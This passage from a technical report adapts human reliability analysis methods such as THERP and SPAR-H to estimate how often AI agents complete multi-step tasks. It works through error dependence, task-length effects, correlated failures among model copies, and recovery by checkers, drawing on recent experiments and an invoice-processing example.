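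Length alone seemed to have little effect on success. When Chen and colleagues padded each item with repetitive filler, raising the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens, success hardly changed. Across all the tests, success correlated more strongly with the number of items (−0.61) than with total length (−0.37). Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

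But the web agents that Albayaydh and colleagues describe did far worse when a task followed a long history of other interactions. One likely reason for the difference is that sentences about green grass are easy to ignore, whereas an agent's history is full of pages and plans that resemble the current task. Testers measuring the effect of a long context should therefore fill it with history from real tasks.

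The order of the items can also matter a great deal. In the test with 2,000 texts, the researchers arranged the same texts, 1,100 with one label and 900 with the other, in seven ways. Models generally did best when the texts with the more common label came first. Among the thirteen models that usually gave a valid answer, the best and worst arrangements differed by 40 to 91 percentage points. Choosing the best and worst of seven after the fact exaggerates the gap, but with about 30 runs per arrangement, chance alone would produce a gap of only about 20 points.

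Chen and colleagues read the reasoning behind 222 wrong answers. In 72% of cases, it mainly covered texts from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. Random shuffles had made little difference in the earlier study. An agent is therefore most at risk when its records are sorted, as a company's records often are.

### The same steps inside a longer task

The questions in Li and colleagues' prompts were unrelated, but the steps of an agent's task usually build on one another. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested whether a model does the same early steps worse when they belong to a longer task of this kind. An HRA analyst who applies step error rates from a short task to a long one assumes that the extra length makes no difference to these steps. Zhao tested this assumption because analyses of how success falls with task length also rely on it.

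The task is a chain of small sums. The model receives a starting number x₀ and two lists of coefficients, a and b, and has to write out every value of

xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

Every value stays between 0 and 9, so no single step is hard. Each 24-step chain is the first half of a 48-step chain, with the same starting number and coefficients. Zhao ran four experiments, fixing the design and main analysis of each before seeing its results. Each experiment used 100 new chains, and the model attempted each chain eight times at each length.

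In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. The error rate over those 24 steps rose by a factor of 2.2, from 12.9% to 28.4%. The model did worse on the longer version of 65 chains, better on 17 and equally well on 18. The next table gives the drop in accuracy for every experiment.

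| Experiment | Model and sampling | Lengths compared | Drop in success on the shared steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
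| Different model | gpt-oss-20b, recommended settings | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

Each chain ran at both lengths, so Zhao tested whether such a drop could be luck by comparing each chain with itself. If length made no difference, each chain would be as likely to do better at one length as at the other. Zhao randomly flipped the signs of the 100 differences, repeated this 20,000 times, and counted how often the average was at least as large as the real one. In the pilot, this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 repetitions.

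The sampling settings barely affected the size of the drop. A temperature of 1 allows more randomness than the 0.6 that Qwen's developers recommend, but the two replications gave similar results. With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did equally well at both lengths on the first six steps, and most of the extra errors in the longer chains came near step 24. On steps 19 to 24, its error rate was 1.8% when the chain ended at 24 and 13.4% when it continued to 48. That is about a sevenfold increase, but the multiplier is not stable, since a fresh set of chains in the experiment on causes had an error rate of 5.4% on the same six steps of the short version.

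That experiment separated three changes that come with a longer chain. Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values, which required an extra sentence in the prompt. For comparison, Zhao also ran the short lists with that sentence. Longer lists accounted for a drop of 11.5 points (interval 7.9 to 15.1), and asking for more values accounted for 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra sentence seemed to help by 3.3 points, though this could be chance. The net drop was 9.5 points, so the longer lists accounted for slightly more than all of it, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt.

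The model also wrote 1.42 times as much when the lists were longer, so the experiment can't show whether it had more trouble finding the right entry or made mistakes because its reasoning was longer. Either way, an agent that has to pick one line from a long table may have the same difficulty.

On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points, or 54%, with an interval of 40% to 69%. Asking for more values caused a drop of 11.4 points, much larger than on Qwen3-8B. Some of this may reflect runs without a usable answer. There were 69 such runs out of 800 at length 96, and at most 17 in any other condition. Even if all 69 had got the shared steps right, the total drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

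Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The error rate per block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in a short chain. A scaffold could do the same for an agent by splitting a long job into parts and starting each one in a clean context, if it can verify the value it passes to the next part. Li and colleagues also recommend a fresh context for steps that need a lot of reasoning.

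Zhao recorded the designs of these experiments in advance but did not deposit them with an outside registry. Both models are open and fairly small. The task is synthetic and involves no tools, so the model never sees the result of an action and can't look anything up again. An agent may do better because it can query one record at a time, or worse because its context fills with material more confusing than a list of digits. The experiments do show that step error rates can depend on the length of the task, so a tester should not assume a constant rate without checking.

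### Do the effects multiply?

Li and colleagues found that putting more questions in a prompt did little harm to questions that needed short reasoning and much more to those that needed long reasoning. This goes against the assumption in HEART and SPAR-H that a condition multiplies the error rate by the same factor whatever the task or other conditions. An analyst who used one factor for the number of items and another for complexity would overestimate the errors on easy steps, underestimate them on hard ones, or both.

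The factor also depends on the model. The table below gives error rates for questions answered alone and in random groups of six, calculated from the accuracies Li and colleagues report. It covers all questions, including those the model often got wrong. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and R1 Qwen 7B is a small model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Questions | Error rate alone | Error rate in sixes | Factor |
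|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | GPQA-Diamond | 10.5% | 11.3% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | GPQA-Diamond | 16.8% | 20.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | MATH-500 | 1.9% | 3.3% | 1.7 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | GPQA-Diamond | 50.9% | 76.4% | 1.5 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | MATH-500 | 7.0% | 30.2% | 4.3 |

The same change in conditions multiplied the error rate by between 1.1 and 4.3. Even within one model, the factor does not transfer between benchmarks, since multiplying R1 Qwen 7B's 50.9% error rate by 4.3 would give more than 200%. Multiplying the odds of error instead, as SPAR-H's correction does, keeps the error rate below 100% and brings the factors closer together, but for this model they are still 3.1 on GPQA-Diamond and 5.7 on MATH-500.

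The questions that lose the most accuracy also differ between models. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy lost on each question had a correlation of only 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.81 for the same model across different group sizes. A table of factors for agents would therefore need separate entries for each model, though each model's entries could be fairly dependable.

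Zhao tested directly whether length has a greater effect when each step depends on the last, by comparing the chains with independent sums in which the previous value was already written out. Doubling the length reduced success on the first 24 independent sums from 99.9% to 96.3%, and the drop was 5.9 percentage points larger for the chains. Measured in odds, however, length had a greater effect on the independent sums, because their error rate rose from only roughly 0.1% to 3.7%. Zhao calls the comparison inconclusive and points out that the independent sums also didn't require the model to look anything up in a list. The choice of scale matters for an HRA because an analyst who measures an effect in percentage points can't apply it as a multiplier to a step with a different error rate.

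The results on independent sums fit Li and colleagues' explanation that the budget for reasoning shrinks. When the number of sums doubled, the tokens the model wrote per sum fell from 54 to 48. On the chains they rose from 144 to 195, but accuracy still fell. Two conditions that look alike to an analyst may therefore cause errors in different ways.

Factors can overlap too. A prompt with more items is also longer, so an analyst who applies separately estimated factors for the number of items and for length counts much of the same effect twice. Human factors overlap in the same way, since an operator who is short of time is usually also under stress. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) study this problem for SPAR-H in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*.

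The invoice example gives an idea of how much these choices matter. Suppose the agent now handles invoices with many lines, from suppliers with long histories. Comparing quantities and prices (step 6) and looking for a duplicate (step 7) become harder, while the other eight steps stay the same. HEART lists overload from too much simultaneous information with a maximum effect of 6. With an assessed proportion of 0.4, the factor is (6 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 3. That number comes from a table about people and serves here only as an illustration, though it is not far from the 2.2 in Zhao's pilot. Tripling the error rate at the two steps from 2% to 6% gives

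0.98^8 × 0.94^2 ≈ 0.752,

so the estimated success rate falls from 81.7% to 75.2%. Multiplying the odds by three instead would give 75.5%, so at error rates this low the scale hardly matters.

The rule for combining factors matters much more. Suppose the analyst also finds that the context is longer at these two steps and assigns that a factor of 3. Multiplying the two factors, as in HEART, raises the error rate at each step to 18% and lowers the estimated success rate to 57.2%. Adding the effects, as in IDHEAS, gives 10% and 68.9%. If the longer context is only a consequence of having more lines, the second factor should be left out, and the estimate stays at 75.2%. A few hundred trials of each step with both conditions present would be enough to distinguish error rates of 6%, 10% and 18%.

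## How does one error change the chance of another?

The product rule treats the ten steps of the invoice task as independent, but they rarely are. An agent that picks the wrong supplier at step 2 because the names are similar will probably compare the bank details with the wrong record at step 3. A blurred scan makes several steps harder. HRA analysts call such links dependence, and most still handle it with the model in THERP.

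### THERP's five levels

Suppose a step fails with probability N when it is independent of the step before it. THERP gives the probability that it fails after the previous step has failed, at five levels of dependence:

| Level | Chance of failing after a failure | If N is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 2% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6.9% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 16% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 51% |
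| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Each formula is a weighted average of N and 1. If a is the weight on 1, all five have the form

a + (1 − a) × N,

where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. Even a step that almost never fails on its own therefore has at least a 5% chance of failing after a failure at the low level. The handbook uses the same formulas for success after success, with the step's success rate in place of N. Under high dependence, a step with a 98% success rate succeeds (1 + 0.98)/2 = 99% of the time after a success.

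The failure and success formulas are consistent only if both steps have the same error rate. If the first step fails with probability p, the formulas together give the second step an overall error rate of a × p + (1 − a) × N. When p equals N, this rate is N, so dependence makes the two steps fail together more often without changing the second step's overall error rate. But if the first step fails 10% of the time and the second 1%, high dependence raises the second step's overall error rate from 1% to 5.5%.

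The weights themselves had no documented basis, as Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimate a from experiments by rearranging the formula:

a = (q − N)/(1 − N),

where q is the chance of failing the second action after failing the first. Their data come from student operators raising the power of a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 trials each, the estimates of a range from 20% to 100%. The two pairs at 100% are adjacent parts of the same procedure step, much like the four valve switches that Bell and Swain counted as a single omission.

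These estimates are preliminary and probably too high, and each depends on only one or two students who failed both actions. Yang and Park had no error rate free of dependence to use for N, so they used SPAR-H's nominal rate of 0.001, but the students failed some actions far more often than that. For one pair, q was 53%, and the nominal rate gives a dependence of 53%. About a third of the students failed the second action anyway, and using that rate for N reduces the dependence to 30%. A tester with hundreds of agent runs could avoid both the small sample and the unsuitable value for N.

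### Choosing a level and setting a floor

In THERP, the analyst chooses the level of dependence by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. SPAR-H uses a lookup table based on whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether new cues appear in between. If the same crew acts twice in the same place within a short time, the table gives complete dependence. If a different crew acts much later, it gives low dependence. A third error in a sequence gets at least moderate dependence, and a fourth gets at least high dependence. Analysts can overuse dependence, and *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H* starts from the premise that they should not expect to apply it often.

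SPAR-H's dependence table is no use for a single agent. The agent performs every step itself, within minutes and in the same context, so the table would rate every pair of steps as completely dependent. This would mean that an agent that got one step wrong would get every later step wrong too.

IDHEAS, a newer model from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), takes the more useful approach of having analysts work out how the first failure changes the context of later actions. An operator might have less time left, for example, or a false belief about which valves are open. The equivalent for an agent is to look at how an error changes the agent's context window, the company's records and the number of actions the agent has left.

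Some regulators also set a floor on the probability of several errors happening together. Four independent errors at 1% each have a joint probability of 1 in 100 million, and an analyst can make the figure even smaller by splitting the task into more steps. The NRC's 2005 guidance on good practice suggests going no lower than about 1 in 100,000 for all the human errors in one accident sequence. Below that level, events that analysts usually leave out, such as an operator's heart attack, could easily matter more than the errors they include. Risk software also discards very unlikely sequences, so without a floor, an unjustified assumption of independence can remove an important sequence before anybody reviews it. However, a fixed floor overstates the risk when the errors really are independent.

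### When dependence raises the success rate

Dependence can raise or lower the chance of failure, depending on what the task requires. As Herberger and Boring explain, positive dependence makes further success more likely after a success, as well as further errors more likely after an error. The next table applies THERP's dependence levels to two cases. In the first, the agent must get all ten invoice steps right. In the second, a company has two safeguards against fraudulent invoices, each of which misses 2% of them, and a fraud succeeds only if both fail.

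| Dependence | All ten steps succeed | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81.7% | 0.04% |
| Low | 82.5% | 0.14% |
| Moderate | 83.9% | 0.32% |
| High | 89.5% | 1.02% |
| Complete | 98.0% | 2.00% |

For example, the success rate under high dependence is 0.98 × 0.99^9 ≈ 0.895. Each of the ten steps still has an overall error rate of 2%, so 1,000 invoices contain an average of 200 errors at every level of dependence. Those errors affect about 183 invoices if the steps are independent, but only about 105 under high dependence. This clustering also makes the safeguards less effective, because they more often fail on the same invoice.

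The result doesn't depend on THERP's formulas. Suppose invoices vary in difficulty, and let S be the agent's success rate per step on a particular invoice. If the steps are independent once the difficulty is fixed, the agent gets all ten right with probability S^10. Its success rate over all invoices is the average, E[S^10]. The function x^10 is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, for x between 0 and 1, so Jensen's inequality gives

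E[S^10] ≥ (E[S])^10.

The right-hand side is the product rule. The two sides are equal only if every invoice is equally difficult. Shared difficulty also makes two safeguards more likely to fail together, by the same argument applied to the error rate 1 − S.

For example, suppose the error rate per step is 1% on 90% of invoices and 11% on the rest, which averages 2%. The success rate is

0.9 × 0.99^10 + 0.1 × 0.89^10 ≈ 0.845,

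compared with 0.817 under independence. If the safeguards' error rates vary in the same way, both fail 0.13% of the time instead of 0.04%.

The steps can have different error rates, as long as the difficult invoices are at least as hard as the others at every step. Otherwise, the effect can reverse. For example, short invoices might lack the details needed to find the purchase order, while long ones are harder to compare line by line. Errors at those two steps would then tend to occur on different invoices, and the success rate would be lower than the product rule predicts.

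Some limits hold under any form of dependence. If p₁ to pₙ are the error rates of the steps, then

1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ) ≤ P(success) ≤ 1 − (largest pᵢ).

The success rate for the invoice task can range from 80%, if no invoice ever contains more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fall on the same 2% of invoices. Dependence can therefore put the success rate at most 1.7 percentage points below the product rule's 81.7%, but as much as 16.3 points above it. These limits are less informative for longer tasks. With 100 steps that each have a 1% chance of error, they are 0% and 99%.

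Adjusting for dependence assumes that the step error rates are averages over all runs. If the tester measured step 6 only in runs that were still correct after step 5, the rate already includes dependence, and adjusting for it would count it twice.

### Three reasons why errors cluster

The term "correlated errors" can refer to three different things, and they don't all change the success rate in the same direction.

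Errors that cluster because of shared difficulty, as in the example of easy and hard invoices, don't cause one another. Correcting the agent's first mistake on a blurred scan would leave the scan blurred and the next mistake just as likely. The product rule then underestimates the agent's chance of completing the whole task, and on some benchmarks built from chains of tasks, agents do succeed more often than the rule predicts.

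An error can also cause later errors, as when the wrong supplier record leads to the wrong bank details. If one error is enough to spoil the result, later errors do no further damage, but they can still distort the estimate. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and a 24% chance at each step afterwards. Its average error rate over ten steps is about 2%, and applying the product rule to that average gives a success rate of about 82%. The actual rate is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, because the task has already failed by the time the error rate rises. This kind of dependence does lower the success rate when the first error is harmless in itself. For example, a failed search changes nothing in the company's records, but it could make the agent more likely to attach the wrong order later.

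Third, step error rates may rise because the task is long. In Zhao's experiments, a model did worse on the same early steps when the chain of sums was longer. Errors in the long version could still be independent of one another, but multiplying step success rates from a short version would overestimate the long version's chance of success.

A tester can distinguish the three with different experiments:

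| Reason for clustering | Error of the product rule | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | Estimate too low | Run each task many times and see whether some tasks fail much more often |
| One error causes others | Estimate too low if any error spoils the result | Add or remove an error in otherwise identical runs |
| Longer tasks raise step error rates | Estimate too high if the rates come from short tasks | Compare the same steps in short and long tasks |

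### Do models do worse after their own mistakes?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of whether a model's mistakes cause more mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models answered without reasoning first. Most were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in this part of the study, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

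To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate after a long history of correct answers, and three models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. But the accuracy of those three also fell when the history contained errors.

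Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The software also removes the model's earlier reasoning from the context, so the model works on each turn afresh. This exception matters because today's leading agents generally reason before they act.

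Realistic tasks are harder to test in this way because their errors are more varied. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are judgements about failed runs, so they can't show that early mistakes caused later ones.

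A later experiment on ALFWorld separates the effect of earlier errors from that of task difficulty. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) first compared ordinary runs by Qwen3-8B in *The Cost of Failure*. The model succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Task difficulty could explain this gap, because harder tasks cause more failed actions and are also less likely to be completed.

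Wang and colleagues therefore paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and added one to three failed actions to the transcript, without changing the simulated house or the number of actions left. For comparison, they added the same number of neutral turns of the same length. The failed actions lowered success by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, and the neutral turns lowered it by 0.9 to 5.9. In matched comparisons, the failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral turns did. That is far less than the 33-point gap between the ordinary runs, so much of the gap probably reflects difficulty, although the worst of those runs may have contained many more than three failed actions.

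The effect can be much larger when a model tries the same question again. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43 problems about shapes, with wrong answers already in the conversation as if the model had given them. Accuracy fell by an average of 37%. Gemini could use up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning, so a limited amount of reasoning doesn't seem to prevent the effect. The result applies more to repeated attempts than to later steps, because a model can copy the earlier answer. Three attempts in one conversation are therefore less likely to produce a correct answer than three separate runs.

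*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small models similarly tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. It attributes 83% of the effect to the text of the call being in the context. Replacing that text with a description of the error removed most of the effect.

Some mistakes persist without making the model any worse at its work. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on processing 400 records one at a time, without reasoning first, and numbering each answer. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number by 10 at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, adding one correctly each time, so every later number was also wrong. When Serval put a reminder of the correct number before each message, the model returned to the right count in all 20 runs, typically after one step.

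Sinha and colleagues' scoring would treat those later steps as correct, but an analyst who counts wrong outputs would find complete dependence. For the invoice agent, counting wrong outputs is usually the relevant method, because a correct calculation based on the wrong order still produces a wrong payment.

Serval's unaltered runs also show that a run's length can affect errors on one part of a step without clearly affecting another. The model's error rate at telling repeated records from new ones rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, while its error rate on simple sums showed no clear change. In most of the extra errors, the model either missed a repeat of a record from at least 150 steps earlier or reported a new record as a repeat.

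Long chains of dependent steps can still succeed. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model computing an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. The paper presents this as evidence against Sinha and colleagues' pessimism. The system repeats its arithmetic and takes the most common answer, so its reliability comes partly from that procedure and not only from the model.

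### Errors in the transcript and errors in the world

Deleting mistakes from the transcript can keep them from causing more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that models did better when the context included only the most recent turns. But an agent's mistakes also change files and databases, and deleting them from the transcript does not undo those changes or reverse a wrong payment.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 319 unfinished runs of a task in which an agent looks up values and enters them in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. In each run, the agent had just saved a wrong value. The researchers changed the transcript to show the agent saving the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid. They then let one of the two models continue and checked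 the next two or three entries that still needed correct values.

With the original transcript, 50% of those entries ended up correct, and with the cleaned one, 44% did. A truthful note that identified the error and gave the right value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. The wrong entry was among those checked in 272 of the 319 runs, so part of the loss may come from models not changing an entry that the transcript showed as correct.

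In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues had models take over a task in a set of simulated apps just after an agent had tried to change a database. They varied whether the change had actually happened and whether the transcript reported success or failure. Compared with an accurate report of the same outcome, a false report of success lowered the success rate on the whole task from 45% to 28%, and a false report of failure lowered it from 49% to 38%.

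An analyst therefore has to consider both the transcript and the state of the world when estimating how an error affects later steps. Suppose the invoice agent schedules a payment, receives an error message and tries again. If the first attempt went through, the company pays twice, even though the agent responded sensibly to the message.

### Copies of the same model

Companies can also run several agents built on the same model, such as three copies that each check every invoice for fraud. *Risk Analysis Techniques* warns of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share weaknesses and fail on the same inputs. In reliability engineering, the NRC uses a similar concept for equipment, the "common-cause component group". This is a group of components that are likely to fail for the same reason, usually with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.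 Copies of one model with the same instructions and tools fit this description closely.

A standard way to estimate the risk is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures come from a cause that makes all of them fail together, and that the rest are independent. If each of three copies misses a fraud with probability p, then

P(all three miss it) ≈ β × p + [(1 − β) × p]³.

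If each of the three copies misses 2% of frauds (p = 2%) and their misses have no shared causes, all three will miss the same fraud in 8 cases out of a million. If 10% of each copy's misses have a cause that affects every copy (β = 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration), all three will miss about 2,000 in a million, or 250 times as many. A fourth copy would hardly help, because nearly all of those 2,000 misses have a shared cause.

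A tester can measure how much shared difficulty contributes by running the model many times on each task. If f is the failure rate on a particular task, two separate runs of that task both fail with probability f². Averaged over all tasks, this is

E[f²] = (E[f])² + Var(f),

so the more the failure rate varies between tasks, the more often the copies fail together. In the extreme case, the model always fails on some tasks and never fails on the others, and a second copy adds nothing.

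Li and colleagues' results suggest that copies of the same model share weaknesses. Crowded prompts made each model less accurate on much the same questions every time, but the questions affected were largely different from one model to another. Using models from different developers should therefore reduce shared failures, though a false entry in the supplier database could cause errors in all of them.

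Copies that work from the same transcript also share any mistakes already in it. Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote among several answers from Gemma3 12B at each turn of the running-total task, and accuracy barely improved. All the answers came from the same model and the same history. A company that wants to benefit from using several copies should at least start each one in a fresh context. This is harder when one copy has to check another's work, because the checker's context must include the answer it is checking.

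## How much do checking and recovery change the estimate?

The product rule treats every error as final, but people catch many of their own mistakes before any harm results. Kelly and Boring point out that workers check themselves, and that safety systems or colleagues catch other errors in time. Bell and Swain's procedure for the NRC leaves recovery until after the other calculations, so that the analyst has to study it only for the errors that matter.

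### Crediting a checker

If an agent makes an error at a step with probability e, and a checker misses a share m of those errors, the rate of uncorrected errors is e × m. Suppose a second agent reviews each of the ten invoice steps before the next one begins. With an error rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%, the uncorrected rate is 0.4% per step, and the success rate is

(1 − 0.02 × 0.20)^10 ≈ 0.961.

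The checker therefore cuts the number of faulty invoices from about 18 in 100 to 4.

The miss rate in this formula is conditional. It is the chance that the checker fails when the agent has already failed, and errors that fooled the agent may be harder to spot than errors in general. An analyst can allow for this with THERP's dependence equations:

| Dependence between agent and checker | Errors missed | Uncorrected errors per step | Success rate |
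|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 0.40% | 96.1% |
| Low | 24% | 0.48% | 95.3% |
| Moderate | 31% | 0.63% | 93.9% |
| High | 60% | 1.20% | 88.6% |
| Complete | 100% | 2.00% | 81.7% |

High dependence removes more than half of the checker's benefit.

Catching an error also helps only if there is time to repair it. In a reactor analysis, a new shift can catch an error only if the emergency lasts until the shift changes. A review of the bank details does little good after the payment has gone out. Even a timely repair can fail. For example, if the agent repairs only 90% of the errors the checker catches, 28% of errors remain instead of 20%, and the success rate is 94.5%.

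This calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose the checker flags 5% of correct steps as wrong, and the agent responds to one in ten of these flags by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. This adds 0.49 percentage points to the error rate per step, more than the 0.4 points from errors the checker misses. The success rate falls from 96.1% to 91.4%.

### Runs that go wrong and recover

An agent without a checker may rely on a wrong value for many steps before it either corrects the value or does something it can't undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a simple model of this. At each step, a run is either clean or contaminated, meaning that it contains an uncorrected error but could still succeed. A contaminated run can also fail irreversibly, so the model has a third state that no run leaves. It has three parameters:

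- q is the probability that a clean run becomes contaminated at the next step.
- r is the probability that a contaminated run recovers and becomes clean.
- b is the probability that a contaminated run fails irreversibly.

The paper works through an example with q = 3% and b = 5%, values chosen for illustration. If the agent never recovers (r = 0), the probability that the run is still clean after 100 steps is 0.97^100, or about 5%. If r is 25%, the probability is about 58%. The table adds results for two other values of r, calculated from the same model.

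| Recovery rate r | Errors that end in failure, b/(b + r) | Clean after 100 steps | Not yet failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 5% | 11% |
| 5% | 50% | 23% | 31% |
| 25% | 17% | 58% | 64% |
| 50% | 9% | 73% | 77% |

The second column corresponds to the checker's miss rate. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, so a share b/(b + r) of errors ends in failure. When r is 25%, the rate of fatal errors is about 3% × 17% = 0.5% per step. The product rule then gives 0.995^100, or 61%, which is close to the model's result.

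In this example, halving the error rate without adding recovery would raise the chance of a clean finish from 5% to 22%. A recovery rate of 5% per step would have about the same effect. However, the model assumes that a recovered run is as good as one that never went wrong. That is optimistic if the failed actions stay in the transcript, where they can cause further errors.

The paper's own data suggest that recovery can be difficult. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the transcript contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. Agents tried to respond to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was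 in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the error after being restored.

These figures can't provide a value for r, because the sample contains only failures and so omits runs that recovered and succeeded. *MASIF* (2026) examined errors within the runs of multi-agent systems and found more recovery. In 20.3% of cases, the agent that made the error repaired it in the same turn or the next one, and in another 14.3% it worked around the error.

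### After the first mistake

Measuring recovery requires runs that succeeded after an error as well as runs that failed. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs of both kinds from software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and biological data analysis. They counted a step as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution.

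Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first mistake was. The researchers released 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, it never acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning. When it did, an error message had usually prompted it, and it noticed without such a prompt in only about one run in seven. Language models judged whether the agent had noticed, and Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and detection as directional.

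Recovery varied greatly between types of work. Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since software tests can expose errors and confirm repairs. Within each type of work, agents that noticed their mistake were hardly more likely to recover than those that didn't. An analyst should therefore base the recovery credit on how many errors agents repair, not how many they notice.

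The labels on individual steps do not supply values for the model of clean and contaminated runs. A step can be correct in itself while the run still depends on an earlier error, so only the final result shows whether the agent has recovered. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, but this does not justify setting q to 3.0% and r to the remaining 59.6%. In more than four in five failed runs in software engineering and computer use, the last step was labelled correct.

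Another 588 runs failed without any single decisive mistake. They make up 43% of all the failures, and a recovery factor attached to a particular error can't account for them.

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether other models could find the first mistake. The best of six judges identified the exact step in 26.8% of the faulty software runs and 32.3% of the faulty computer-use runs. The judges were better at telling whether a run contained any mistake, but they wrongly flagged many runs that had none. GPT-5.5 missed 18% of the faulty software runs, close to the 20% in the invoice example, but its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 55% of the runs without mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only about 17%, but it missed 68% of the faulty runs. Assessing a checker therefore requires its false-alarm rate as well as its miss rate.

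The researchers then trained a small model, Scout, on the labelled runs and used it to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task:

| Benchmark | Success with one attempt | Success when Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

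Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the largest gain amounts to seven or eight of them. Scout also scored each attempt as a whole after it had ended, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would gain from a warning at its first mistake. Some users also can't choose among finished attempts. For example, a company can't pay the same invoice five times in order to pick the best attempt.

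### A million steps without an error

Checking can work much better when the steps are tiny and their results are easy to compare. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The goal is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The system made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly.

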